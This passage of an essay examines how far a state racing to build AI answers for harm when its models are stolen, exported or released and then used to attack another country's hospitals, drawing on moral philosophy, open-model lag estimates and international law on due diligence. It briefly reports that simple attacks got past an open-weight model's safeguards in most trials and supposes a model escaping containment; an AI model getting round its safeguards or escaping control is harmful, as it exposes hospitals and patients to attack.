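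The evidence that people recognise enabling as a separate category is weaker. For the culpable version of Remove, only one more participant chose "enabling" than chose "doing". More than half chose "enabling" for the innocent version of Push, although John had pushed the cart himself. Some may have used the word as a gentler description of harm that nobody intended. The compensation ratings avoid this problem because participants did not have to choose a label.

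If the ratings carry over to states, A owes C nearly as much for knowingly enabling the attack as it would for carrying it out, and rather little if it could not have known. But in these cases, no second person freely chooses to cause the injury. Once John has moved the rock, gravity alone causes it. Participants might have asked less of John if another man had then decided to aim the cart at Tom.

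John also differs from a racing state in what he knows and what he would lose by being careful. He is either certain that Tom will be hurt or has no way of knowing. A state that leaves a security gap usually knows there is some risk, a case that none of the experiments covers. John would lose nothing by being careful, while A might lose its lead by slowing down. The results are therefore most useful for judging a state that sells to a buyer it knows is planning an attack, and least useful for judging one that was careless about theft.

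Some philosophers doubt that it matters much whether someone does or allows harm. James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Most people struggle to see a moral difference. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives Quinn's answer, that the distinction affects how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is if unjustified. The police need less reason than a neighbour to enter someone's home, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's. If Quinn is right, calling A's conduct enabling may make it easier to justify, but does not make it less wrong if A has no justification.

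*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* raises the broader doubt that the line between doing and allowing may not mark any deep division in the world, and that the project of drawing it looks less promising as philosophers add ever finer distinctions. This is a good reason not to let a state's responsibility depend only on whether its conduct is labelled doing or allowing. It is less of a reason to ignore the facts behind the label, such as whether the patients would have been safe if A had never built the model.

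### Supplying the means

In most of the cases of enabling that philosophers discuss, someone removes protection from a person who is already in danger. A instead gives B a powerful new tool, which Barry also counts as enabling. His example is a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorise its own people. In his view the seller contributes to the harm, and knowingly giving others the means to do harm is a "particularly problematic" way of contributing.

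This makes it hard for A to rely on the view that enabling harm is no worse than allowing it. Foot and Rickless apply that view to someone who removes an obstacle to an existing danger. If the gang had no means of attacking hospitals before it got A's model, the patients were in no such danger. They were more like the man on the gallows, because nothing threatened him until someone pulled the lever. Rickless himself says that the person who pulls it does harm.

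The gang's lack of skill kept the patients safe until A's model gave it the ability to attack. A could reply that the gang already wanted to attack, so the danger was there and the lack of skill was the rock in the way. That reply is stronger if the gang was already attacking hospitals with cruder tools. Even then, giving an attacker a better weapon is more like giving a moving cart another push than taking away a rock. A's best answer is that B would soon have found an equally good model elsewhere, in which case the patients would have been no better off without A.

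### What a state may do for its own people

A government that races to develop AI will usually say it does so to protect its citizens from a rival and to secure the technology's benefits for them. States do have special duties to their own people. McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, bases these duties partly on reciprocity, since compatriots benefit from one another's contributions to shared projects and owe something in return. He also thinks people owe gratitude to the nation itself for things such as its language, institutions and culture. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, argues that national attachments are valuable in themselves and make collective projects such as social justice easier to achieve.

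How much these duties can excuse depends on what a state does to outsiders. McMahan compares nations with families. A parent may buy her child an expensive present even if the money would do more good for poorer children. If she cannot save everyone, she may save her own child instead of two strangers. But she may not kill an innocent child to get organs for her own two children, even if they need transplants. Partiality therefore justifies the most when someone gives benefits, less when they prevent harm and least when they cause it. McMahan expects the limits to be tighter for nations, because the ties between compatriots are a weaker basis for partiality than family ties.

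Miller defends partiality but accepts a similar limit, since he thinks states must also respect human rights, which includes a duty not to harm. Pogge, a critic of partiality, argues in *The bounds of nationalism* (1996) that the priority people give to compatriots is limited in scope. Elsewhere he has accused the world's affluent of harming the global poor by upholding arrangements that foreseeably and avoidably keep them in poverty. If that counts as harm, preferring one's own countrymen does little to excuse it. In *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor* (2012), Steinhoff criticizes Pogge's inference from what states do to what individual citizens are responsible for. A's taxpayers might be able to raise a similar objection if they had to pay for the damage in C, but it would not help A's government.

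Suppose A can afford to repair the software in 500 hospitals. It may choose its own 500 over C's, even if C's are in worse condition, because it is choosing whom to help. Now suppose A spends the same amount on training its next model, which will benefit its citizens, instead of on securing its current one. If the current model escapes and disables C's hospitals, A cannot excuse itself by saying that it put its own citizens first. The amount of money and the damage may be the same in both cases, but in the second A saved money by spending less on containing a danger it had created.

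The organ transplant case is harsher than A's in one respect, because the parent needs the other child to die, while A gains nothing from any death in C. A closer comparison would be a parent who keeps a loaded gun in her car to protect her children and leaves the car unlocked in a street where thieves are active. Her duty to her children might justify having the gun, but not leaving the car unlocked, because locking it would not make them less safe. A can appeal to its citizens' safety only if better security would have delayed it and the delay would have put them in danger. This rules out the excuse for quick, easy precautions, such as checking who can copy the weights, but leaves it more open to argument for protections that take years to build.

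### Burdens that foreigners need not bear

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, points out that states sometimes have to treat foreigners better than their own citizens. Using customary law as a rough guide to settled moral principles, he observes that a state may divert a river at the expense of its own people downstream, or let factory fumes damage its citizens' health or property, but may not do either to people in another country.

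Legal limits on compensation work in the same way. When Goodin was writing, the US Price-Anderson Act capped the liability of civilian nuclear operators at $560 million. If the Fermi reactor in Detroit had partly melted down and spread pollution into Canada, he says, the cap would not have applied to the Canadian damage under international law. By the same reasoning, to help its AI developers race, A could limit what they owe to victims at home, but it could not expect C to accept that limit for its own victims.

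One explanation for these rules is that a country resembles a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. A citizen who puts up with a factory's fumes also gets roads, schools and protection from the state. Foreigners get none of these benefits, so the state may not make them share the burdens. By this reasoning, A may ask its own people to live with some extra risk from a hurried AI programme, because they also gain from it, but may not ask the same of people in C.

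Goodin thinks this explanation is flawed. Foreign workers often contribute more to a country than they receive and still lack the full benefits of membership. Some severely disabled citizens receive more than they contribute, and nobody thinks they should lose their citizenship. If membership depended on contributions, both groups would have a different status. He concludes that nationality matters morally only because it usually goes with some further feature, which foreigners may sometimes have too.

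A might also use the club idea to argue that, if its exports or open models brought large benefits to C, people in C had joined the club and should accept some of the risk. But benefits that A chose to send are weak evidence that anyone in C agreed to bear the risk in return. The argument would be stronger if C had negotiated access to the model fully aware of the danger, and it fails completely for a stolen model that has brought C nothing.

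In Goodin's example of the fumes, the state only allows its factories to emit them, and the rule still applies. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since the factories are in A and under its laws, and B may not be. But the example still undermines the idea that a government has no duties to foreigners unless its own officials cause the damage.

### How much cost a state may shift by enabling

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland suggest that enabling harm is easier to justify than doing harm when the agent shifts a burden from some people to others. Many people would let a firefighter move a net from under one person to catch five. But enabling harm seems harder to justify than allowing harm when the agent shifts a burden from himself to someone else.

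Barry and Øverland's book gives a severe example of the second kind, in which a man removes a rock to protect his own limb from a runaway cart, and this lets a different runaway cart kill an innocent person. Barry and Øverland consider this plainly impermissible, but Woollard doubts that it is so plain. Their disagreement shows that judgements about enabling are unsettled even when the enabler stands to lose much less than the victim.

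A's government could say that it resembles the firefighter, because it is protecting millions of citizens in danger rather than itself. But that defence requires it to count everybody's life equally. Suppose that racing saves 100 lives in A that a rival would otherwise have taken, and leads to 80 deaths in C. A could then argue that it had moved the net to where it would save more people. If racing instead saved 80 lives in A and led to 100 deaths in C, A could justify it only by giving preference to its own citizens. A state might be allowed that preference when it merely fails to rescue foreigners, but it has much less room for it when it puts them in danger.

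The size of the threat also matters. Woollard thinks Bob may drive off in his own car when his life depends on it, but he would have a much weaker case if he only wanted to get to a meeting. Similarly, a government that hurried because it faced a real threat of invasion would have a stronger justification than one that hurried so that its companies could set world standards. Either government would also have to show that hurrying was likely to help. The race models discussed earlier suggest that a rival may hurry in response, and then A's citizens may be no safer than before.

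Someone who was justified in contributing to a harm may still owe the victim compensation. Barry imagines Susan, one of many people who dump waste in a river and together poison a woman downstream. He thinks that if Susan would otherwise have lost her job, she may have been justified in dumping the waste, but she still owes the woman compensation. A government that reasonably decided to race could likewise owe C help with its losses. A could then put its own people first in an emergency without leaving foreigners to bear the resulting losses alone.

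### A's part in each variant

#### Theft

When B steals the model, it is unclear whether A enabled the harm or allowed it, because the answer depends on which part of A's conduct counts. A enabled the harm if what counts is its action of building the model and putting it on a computer, but allowed the harm if what counts is its omission in failing to keep B out. Woollard complains that Barry and Øverland do not explain how to choose the relevant fact.

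If A dismisses the guards at its data centre, its omission is worse than a bystander's because A built the model they were guarding, even though building it may have been reasonable. Under McMahan's rule about withdrawing protection, the dismissal could seem merely to allow harm, since the guards are A's own and A has to keep paying them. But a man who keeps a tiger also owns the fence and pays to maintain it. If he lets the fence rot and the tiger kills a neighbour, his omission is worse than that of a stranger who failed to help, because he brought the tiger there.

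A's earlier actions also affect what it should do after the theft. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a case from Jason Hanna in which a woman has put poison in a teapot and can later either warn the person about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. Intuitively, she must give the warning. A did nothing as bad as she did, so its duty is probably weaker. But it has a stronger reason than other countries to tell C's hospitals that the model was stolen and to help them prepare.

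If A took every precaution it reasonably could, it resembles the innocent John in Remove, and participants asked little of him. If A knew about the weakness and left it to save time, it is closer to the culpable John, although he was certain that Tom would be hurt and A was not certain that anyone would be. Distillation is more clearly a case of enabling, because A's own servers answer B's questions. How much A is to blame still depends on whether it could have noticed what B was doing.

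#### Export

Exporting AI is clearly an action by A, because A approved the sale. If A knew that the buyer meant to attack hospitals, the sale is the form of enabling that Barry considers especially bad, and A's duties to its citizens can excuse very little of it. The profits are merely a benefit to those citizens, and nobody may help to kill strangers for a benefit. If A checked the buyer and found nothing wrong, it is an innocent enabler.

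If B uses the model through servers in A, A can cut off B's access during an attack, which it could not do if it had handed over the weights. A's part in the harm can therefore change while the attack is under way. Quinn describes a man on a train heading towards someone tied to the track. The man could stop the train but chooses not to, because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn says the man kills the person on the track, since he is using the train's motion for his own purpose. Suppose A learns of the attack but keeps B's access open to avoid losing the customer to a rival. The servers are then running for A's purposes as well as B's, and A's conduct comes close to doing harm.

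#### Open release

Releasing a model is also an action by A's government that supplies the means. Not knowing who will misuse the model is a weak excuse, since John would be no less culpable for removing the rock if he knew someone was sitting at the bottom of the hill but not who. But John knows what the result will be, whereas a release might lead to many attacks or none.

Open release also gives A a defence that does not rely on favouring its own people. C's engineers can use the model to find and repair weak points before B attacks. If A had good evidence that release would leave C's patients safer overall, it could justify the release as being in those patients' interests, even if some of them later died in an attack. The defence is much weaker if C's hospitals have nobody who can do the repairs, or if attackers can use the model within hours while repairs take months.

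Often, though, a private developer publishes the model and the government does not prevent it. That omission looks more like Stayback than Remove. But Goodin's factory owners are also private, and a state must not let their fumes drift across the border.

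## Would the harm have happened anyway?

The most common defence of a racing state is that its rival would have done the same. A's government says that if it had not built the model, the rival would have built a similar one, and B would have used that to attack the hospitals. A can make the same argument about selling or releasing a model. If this replaceability argument is right, the patients in C would have been no better off if A had not built, sold or released its model.

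The argument mixes three claims that need different evidence. A may mean that it made no difference, because B would have done the same harm at the same time with another model. A may mean only that the harm came sooner than it would have otherwise. Or A may mean that holding back would have made matters worse, for instance because the rival would have sold B a model with weaker safeguards. A minister who says "they would have got it anyway" and adds, when pressed, "within the year" has moved from the first claim to the second.

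Even if an attack would have happened later anyway, its timing can matter a great deal to the person harmed. Suppose a woman in C dies in March because B has locked her hospital's scanners. Without A's model, B could not have attacked until November, when she would have been at home and well. Someone else might have died then, so the number of deaths might have been the same, but she would have survived the attack.

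### Where the but-for test fails

Courts usually test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. The test works well when there is one source of danger, but it fails when there are several and each is enough to cause the harm. Suppose two people separately light fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. The test implies that neither person caused the loss, because the other's fire would have burned the house down anyway.

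Richard Wright, one of Moore's critics, is known for a test that avoids this result. Under it, conduct counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were actually present and together enough to produce the harm. Each fire passes, because each is a necessary part of such a set that leaves out the other fire.

A's case is usually simpler than the two fires, because B attacked with A's model while the rival's was still in the laboratory. It is closer to Barry's example in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, in which Jill shoots Bob, and Andy's bullet would have hit him if hers had missed. Jill has still harmed Bob. Similarly, the rival's model did nothing to the patients, however soon it would have been ready, because B never used it. So the replaceability argument cannot show that A contributed nothing, but at most that A's contribution left the victims no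 worse off than they would have been without it.

### Robinson's island

Barry and Øverland deal with a harder case, in which many people contribute to a harm and no single contribution seems to make a difference. *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019), a critical response to their book, sets out their main example. Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and fifty others shovel garden waste into the lake until the water rises and Robinson drowns. The other fifty loads were enough to drown him, so he would have died even if Tom had stayed at home.

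A sceptic concludes that Tom did nothing wrong. Barry and Øverland find this position powerful but counterintuitive, and they answer it by looking more closely at how Robinson died. Suppose that forty loads are enough to flood the island. If people tip their waste in one after another, the first forty loads drown Robinson and the other eleven contribute nothing. If they all tip at once, part of each load helps to raise the water, and without any one of them Robinson would have died in a slightly different way. On this view, Tom has a reason to keep his waste out of the lake because it might be among the conditions that actually kill Robinson. The reason is stronger if the chance of this is high or the outcome is very bad. Tom may also weigh what he would lose by refraining and what good his act would do for others.

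Shelly Kagan's rival account is based on the chance of changing the outcome. In his example, a shop orders 25 more chickens each time it sells 25. A customer's purchase probably changes nothing, but if total sales come to an exact multiple of 25, the shop would have ordered fewer chickens without it. If the customers all know that the shop will sell 67 chickens that day, no single purchase matters, since the shop would reorder 50 even if one customer stayed away. Kagan accepts that nobody then has this kind of reason not to buy. Barry and Øverland can still fault the first 50 buyers, whose purchases did lead to the orders.

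Their account applies to A more easily than to Tom. Before the attack, the developer of the best model has good reason to expect attackers to prefer it. Afterwards, investigators may be able to find out which model B used. If it was A's, A was one of the actual conditions of the harm.

*Individual contributions to collective harm* raises three objections. One is that, on this account, people who know they will be outside the set that does the harm, such as the last 17 of the 67 customers, have no reason to refrain. Many people think there is always some reason not to buy factory-farmed meat or vote for an evil politician, even when refraining would change nothing. For AI, though, the result seems acceptable. If a developer could be certain that no attacker would ever use its model, because they all had better ones, it would have no reason to withhold the model for C's sake, but developers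 can rarely be certain of that.

Another objection is that the reason is too easily outweighed. If the chance of belonging to the set is small, ordinary benefits will justify the act. This is a serious problem in a race, because governments expect enormous benefits from AI and can always claim that B is unlikely to pick their model.

The most basic objection is that belonging to a harmful set may not be wrong in itself. Mary drives a gas-guzzling SUV through the desert for fun, and her emissions make countless people very slightly thirstier in a drought. Drivers together do great harm, but it does not follow that Mary's drive was wrong, since her own share may be too small to matter. The paper suggests that an account not based on causation might do better. But Mary's case is a poor match for A's, because a single model may give a gang all the skill it lacked. A would then be less like Tom,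 who dumps one load of waste, than like someone who dumps forty.

### "If we do not sell, others will"

Arms exporters have long used the replaceability argument. One reply is that replacements are seldom perfect, since another seller might charge more, deliver later, supply a worse weapon or refuse the customer. A should therefore have to name a supplier that was able and willing to serve B, and say when it would have delivered.

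Another reply is that the excuse would clear everybody. In another version of Barry's polluted river example, ten people acting independently kill Sally with their waste, although any five loads would have been enough. Each could say that she would have died anyway from the other nine loads. Barry thinks we would "rightly scoff" at this, and that each of the ten owes compensation. If A and its rival both supply attackers, and each cites the other, C's patients should not be left with nobody answerable to them.

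But Barry's own theory does not fit this case well, because no single one of the ten gave rise to cost. Sally would have died even if one of them had stayed at home. Barry leaves open whether harming people who would have suffered anyway is morally equivalent to making them worse off. The replaceability argument may therefore reduce what A owes without cancelling it.

The claim that a refusal would make matters worse is harder to dismiss. In a well-known example from 1973, Bernard Williams described George, an out-of-work chemist who can have a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to a man who will do the work with more zeal. Williams used the case to argue against utilitarianism, the view that acts should be judged by their results. On that view, George should take the job. Williams thought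 this ignored the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do.

Governments have more reason than George to consider consequences, and some evidence may support A. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the American developer Anthropic, describes simulated attacks in which simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against the safeguarded versions of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but if the findings are right, a customer who buys access to a safeguarded American model may be less dangerous than one who uses GLM-5.3. That advantage is lost once B has the weights.

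Even where the claim is true, it may not justify the sale. Barry distinguishes what people ought to do from what they ought to do if they are going to do wrong. An army that fights an unjust war should still spare civilians, but sparing them does not make the war just. If A is determined to sell to a dubious customer, it should sell the safest version it can, but C can still object that A should not have sold at all.

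### What eight months are worth

In an example with invented figures, B obtains A's model and does $100 million of harm in C every month for 24 months, or $2.4 billion in all. The attacks then stop because C has replaced the software B was exploiting. If A had kept the model from B, a rival's equally good model would have reached B eight months later. B would still have attacked for the remaining 16 months and done $1.6 billion of harm. A's marginal harm is the other $800 million, which is the harm that would not have happened, or not so soon, had A acted otherwise.

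Now suppose the rival was moving fast partly because A was racing, and would otherwise have finished four months later. If A had not raced, the rival's model would have reached B after twelve months, not eight. B would then have done $1.2 billion of harm, and A's marginal harm is also $1.2 billion. In general, if B does *h* of harm a month, the rival's model would have arrived *g* months after A's, and A's racing sped the rival up by *r* months, then A's marginal harm is *h* × (*g* + *r*), up to the total that B actually did.

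If a state's racing helped to speed up a rival, the state cannot excuse itself by saying that the rival would have caused the same harm anyway. Suppose a driver challenges another to a race through a town and hits a pedestrian. He cannot excuse himself by saying that the other car was just behind and would have hit her a second later, because it was only going that fast to keep up with him. The other driver chose to accept the challenge, just as A's rival chose to speed up, but both choices were easy to foresee.

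An official deciding on one export when the race is already under way may reasonably use the eight-month figure to judge what difference the sale will make, because the official cannot change the rival's past speed. But the government that ran the race cannot use that figure to defend its whole policy. *r* can also be negative. If A's programme had slowed the rival by two months, perhaps by buying up scarce chips, the baseline would be six months and the marginal harm $600 million.

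The example assumes that the rival's model would certainly have reached B, that B would have used it at once and done as much harm with it each month, and that the attacks would have ended on the same date. It also assumes that C's defences would have stayed the same while B waited. Suppose instead that the hospitals would have used either delay to repair their systems and so halved the monthly damage.

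| Rival's model would have reached B after | A's marginal harm, constant defences | A's marginal harm, improved defences |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | $0.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 12 months | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |

With better defences, B would have done only $600 million of harm in the last twelve months, so A's marginal harm rises to $1.8 billion. An early leak does harm both by bringing the attack forward and by taking away time to prepare for it. Defenders use that time when they get it. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders before attackers had anything similar, and Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

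A's case is stronger if the assumption about the end date is wrong. If B would have attacked for 24 months whenever it started, a delay would not have reduced the total harm, and A would have changed only when the harm happened and who suffered it.

### How far away the next model is

If A keeps its model private and B steals or buys it, B's most likely substitute is an open-weight model of the same ability, since anyone can download one. The length of the interval then depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves.

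*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate. It measures how long before an open model a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open models were between two and six months behind when they came out. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case a thief inside A's data centre would gain a longer lead than these figures.

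The research group Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up once the closed model was no longer statistically significantly better. When it required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch thinks its main figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 tests, put the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. The paper warns that the outside companies hosting open models for private testing may run them less well, which may explain part of the difference.

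B attacks hospitals through their software, so the lag in hacking ability is more relevant than the lag in general ability. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. By October, its successor GLM-5.3 led the open models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that it was 6 to 7 months behind the frontier, but warned that some scores rest on only a few tests.

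How far a model trails the leading models overall can be a poor guide to how far it trails them in hacking. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 comparable to a closed model from six months earlier in overall ability and to one from four months earlier in hacking. Kimi K3 seems to lag more in hacking than overall. Raschka puts it only 95 days behind overall at launch, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent leading models in hacking.

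At the invented rate of $100 million a month, Raschka's 93-day lag would make A's marginal harm about $300 million, and a lag of 6 to 7 months would make it $600 million to $700 million. These figures don't account for racing or better defences. If A released the best open model itself, its marginal harm would depend instead on how long somebody else would have taken to release one as good. Raschka finds the leading Chinese and American open models about three months apart, which is a rough guide to that interval.

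### Whether racing shortens the gap

None of these estimates measures how much one country's racing speeds up another, and this cannot be worked out from the lag between them alone. Suppose that, without a race, country A would reach some level of AI ability in December and its rival would reach it six months later, in June. A races and reaches it in September instead. If the rival does not respond, the lag grows to nine months. If the rival responds by finishing in March, the lag is still six months. A could then cite the unchanged lag as proof that it had not affected its rival, even though its racing had brought the rival's model forward by three months.

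It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's estimate of the average lag in general ability rose from three months (2023 to October 2025) to four in early 2026, while AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, judged by the length of the tasks models can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though Mozilla champions open software and such rates can change quickly. The race experiment described earlier, in which players responded to their opponents' last moves, makes it likely that racing speeds up rivals, but it doesn't show by how many months.

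Distillation lets a leader's progress speed up its rivals more directly, because each better model gives them better answers to train on. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of two leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Its developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios' request for comment. How much ability distillation transfers is also disputed. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models distilled without permission do not fully match the originals' performance, even if they seem comparable on some tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true and cites the hacking ability of an earlier model, GLM-5.1.

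If B would otherwise have used a distilled copy of A's model, A can hardly treat that copy as an independent source. The copy could not have existed until A had built the original, and it would have come later if A had moved more slowly. To work out its own marginal harm, A would have to ask when the rival could have reached the same ability without A's help, which may be much later than when the copy appeared.

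## When a state answers for what private developers do

In the hospital example so far, A has built the model itself, but in practice the builder is usually a company. A's government can therefore tell C that it neither built nor released the model, and that any responsibility belongs to the company.

C has two possible answers in international law. It can argue that the company's conduct counts as A's own, which is a question of attribution. Or it can accept that the company acted privately and complain that A's government failed to take precautions, such as making the company test the model or secure its data centre. That complaint relies on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable measures against harm that it knows about or can foresee. A state breaches this duty only if it was careless, even when harm occurs.

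### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

The International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules of attribution in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts widely treat these rules as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. Under the rules, a state is not normally responsible for private conduct, even by its own citizens on its own territory. The articles recognise several exceptions, four of which could apply to an AI developer.

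A state answers for what its organs do, including its army, ministries and intelligence agencies. If one of A's intelligence agencies trained the model and an officer posted it online in the course of his work, A would answer for the release even if he had disobeyed orders.

A state also answers for what a private body does when exercising governmental authority that the state's law has given it. A firm that guards prisoners for the state is a standard example. If A's law let a company decide which foreign buyers could have advanced models, those decisions would count as A's. But training a model to sell to the public is ordinary business, even if a ministry is among the customers.

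Private conduct can later count as the state's if the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. In 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, did not treat the seizure itself as Iran's act. But it held that the militants were acting for Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. Praise alone does not amount to adoption, so a minister in A could congratulate a laboratory on its new model without making the release an act of A.

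A state also answers for private conduct that it instructs, directs or controls, so in a race C is most likely to argue that A was steering the company. The ICJ set a high standard for control in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contras, a rebel force. The Court held that the United States was not responsible for the contras' violations of the laws of war merely because it had financed, trained and equipped them and helped to choose their targets. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations occurred. In 2007, when deciding whether Serbia was responsible for the Srebrenica massacre, the Court confirmed that a state must control the particular operation, not just the group in general. It rejected the looser "overall control" test that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had applied to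 organised armed groups.

Few laboratories depend on a government as heavily as the contras did. Research grants, cheap electricity, military contracts and speeches about winning the race would not give A effective control over a company's decision to release a model. Nor would owning the company, unless A used its ownership to bring about the release. C would need more specific evidence, such as a minister's order to publish the weights by a certain date. The American AI Action Plan praises open models but leaves the decision to release them to developers, so a company that published one in response would still be acting on its own behalf.

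Evidence that A ordered the release would make the release A's act, but the attack would remain B's unless A also controlled B. No general rule of international law forbids a state to release an AI model, so C would have to identify a duty that A broke by releasing it, such as the duty under article 16 not to knowingly assist another state's wrongful act, or the duty of due diligence. So even if a state agency had built the model, C might have to make much the same argument as it would against a state whose companies built it.

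### The state's own failure to take care

A due diligence claim does not depend on who ran the laboratory. In the classic precedent, Trail Smelter, a tribunal held Canada responsible after fumes from a private company's smelter there damaged land in the United States. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, summarises the principle the tribunal stated in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, to cause significant injury to another state or to people there.

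In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ applied a similar duty to a danger that someone had deliberately created. In 1946, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The Court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it concluded in 1949 that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. It held that every state has an obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

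Iran was responsible in the Tehran case even for the period before Khomeini's endorsement. The militants were then acting privately, but Iran knew that the embassy was in danger, could have protected it and did nothing. C's claim against A would be harder to make than the one against Iran, because treaties specifically required Iran to protect the embassy.

The ILC wrote a separate set of draft articles in 2001 on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Article 3 requires the state where an activity takes place to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across the border, or at least to minimise the risk. The state must make its best efforts but need not guarantee success. The draft articles count an activity as risky if it has a high probability of causing significant harm or a low probability of causing a disaster. Judged by probability and scale alone,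 an AI model with a small chance of disabling hundreds of hospitals at once could qualify.

More recently, the ICJ found in its advisory opinion on climate change that a state may be responsible if it fails to regulate greenhouse gas emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. Ridings (2025) notes in *Due Diligence in International Law* that the Court called the standard of care "stringent" but did not explain what this requires that a lower standard would not.

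According to UNIDIR, the duty has two conditions, which are that the state has power over the source of the risk and that it knows about the risk or anticipates it. Suppose a company tells A's government in January that its new model can break into hospital networks, and that it will publish the weights in February. If the government can delay the release, both conditions hold and A has to act. A would not meet the knowledge condition if the company had hidden its test results and nothing had aroused suspicion, and it would probably have no power over the release if the company were in another country.

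The law is less settled on how much A should find out for itself. In Corfu Channel, the ICJ refused to assume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they were in its waters. But Oyarzábal (2026), an ILC member, points out in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* that due diligence has historically included the vigilance of a good government in looking for risks, and adds that technological capability raises the standard of what a state should know. On that view, a state with its own AI testing institute could not plead ignorance as easily as one with no means of testing a model.

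### Does the duty cover digital harm?

Governments broadly agree that international law applies to what they do online, but they disagree about whether it imposes a binding duty of due diligence on them. According to UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security International law* (2026), a UN group of government experts recognised "certain expectations regarding due diligence" in its 2012–13 talks. In 2015, another group agreed that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by digital means, but expressly made this a voluntary norm.

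A 2021 report explained that, under the norm, a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of such an act or if someone has notified it in good faith. The state should then take reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity, but it has no duty to monitor everything on its networks. Some lawyers would go further; *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026), for example, treats monitoring as part of the duty to prevent cyber harm across borders.

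This norm might not cover a criminal gang's ransom attack unless a government was behind it, because an internationally wrongful act is normally a breach by a state. The Corfu Channel duty may be more useful to C, because it covers acts "contrary to the rights" of other states, which private people can also commit.

Coco and de Souza Dias (2021) argue in *Cyber Due Diligence* that C does not need a special rule for cyberspace. They say states already have a "patchwork" of duties to protect others, which apply online unless a rule excludes them. The two general duties are the Corfu Channel duty and a duty to prevent significant harm across borders, even from lawful activities. The others come from human rights law, which requires states to protect people within their jurisdiction, and from the law of armed conflict.

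C can point to some expert support. During the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 130 scholars and practitioners accepted that states already had obligations to prevent cyber operations against health care from their territory or jurisdiction. The second edition of the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, also records agreement among its experts that a general rule of due diligence binds states online. But neither group spoke for governments. Coco and de Souza Dias themselves list four governments that had expressed scepticism about the rule by 2021: Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

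The legal scholar Kenny (2023) presents the sceptics' case. On this view, due diligence only describes how hard a state must try to meet some other obligation, so C must first identify that obligation. Kenny traces Albania's duty in Corfu Channel to the right of ships to pass innocently through coastal waters. In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ warned that its ruling on the duty to prevent genocide did not establish a rule for every other duty of prevention. Kenny concludes that states chose a voluntary norm for cyberspace, and that too few have acted as though a binding one existed. On this account, scholars who claim to have found a binding rule are describing the law they would like to exist.

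Coco and de Souza Dias agree with Kenny that due diligence is best understood as a standard attached to other duties. They disagree with Kenny over whether the duty in Corfu Channel was a general one, and whether it applies to new technology without further agreement. Kenny's reading of the case seems too narrow. The Court described the duty not to let one's territory be used for harmful acts as every state's obligation, and listed it separately from the freedom of maritime communication. Ridings also observes that many states use the Corfu Channel formula when they explain how international law applies in cyberspace.

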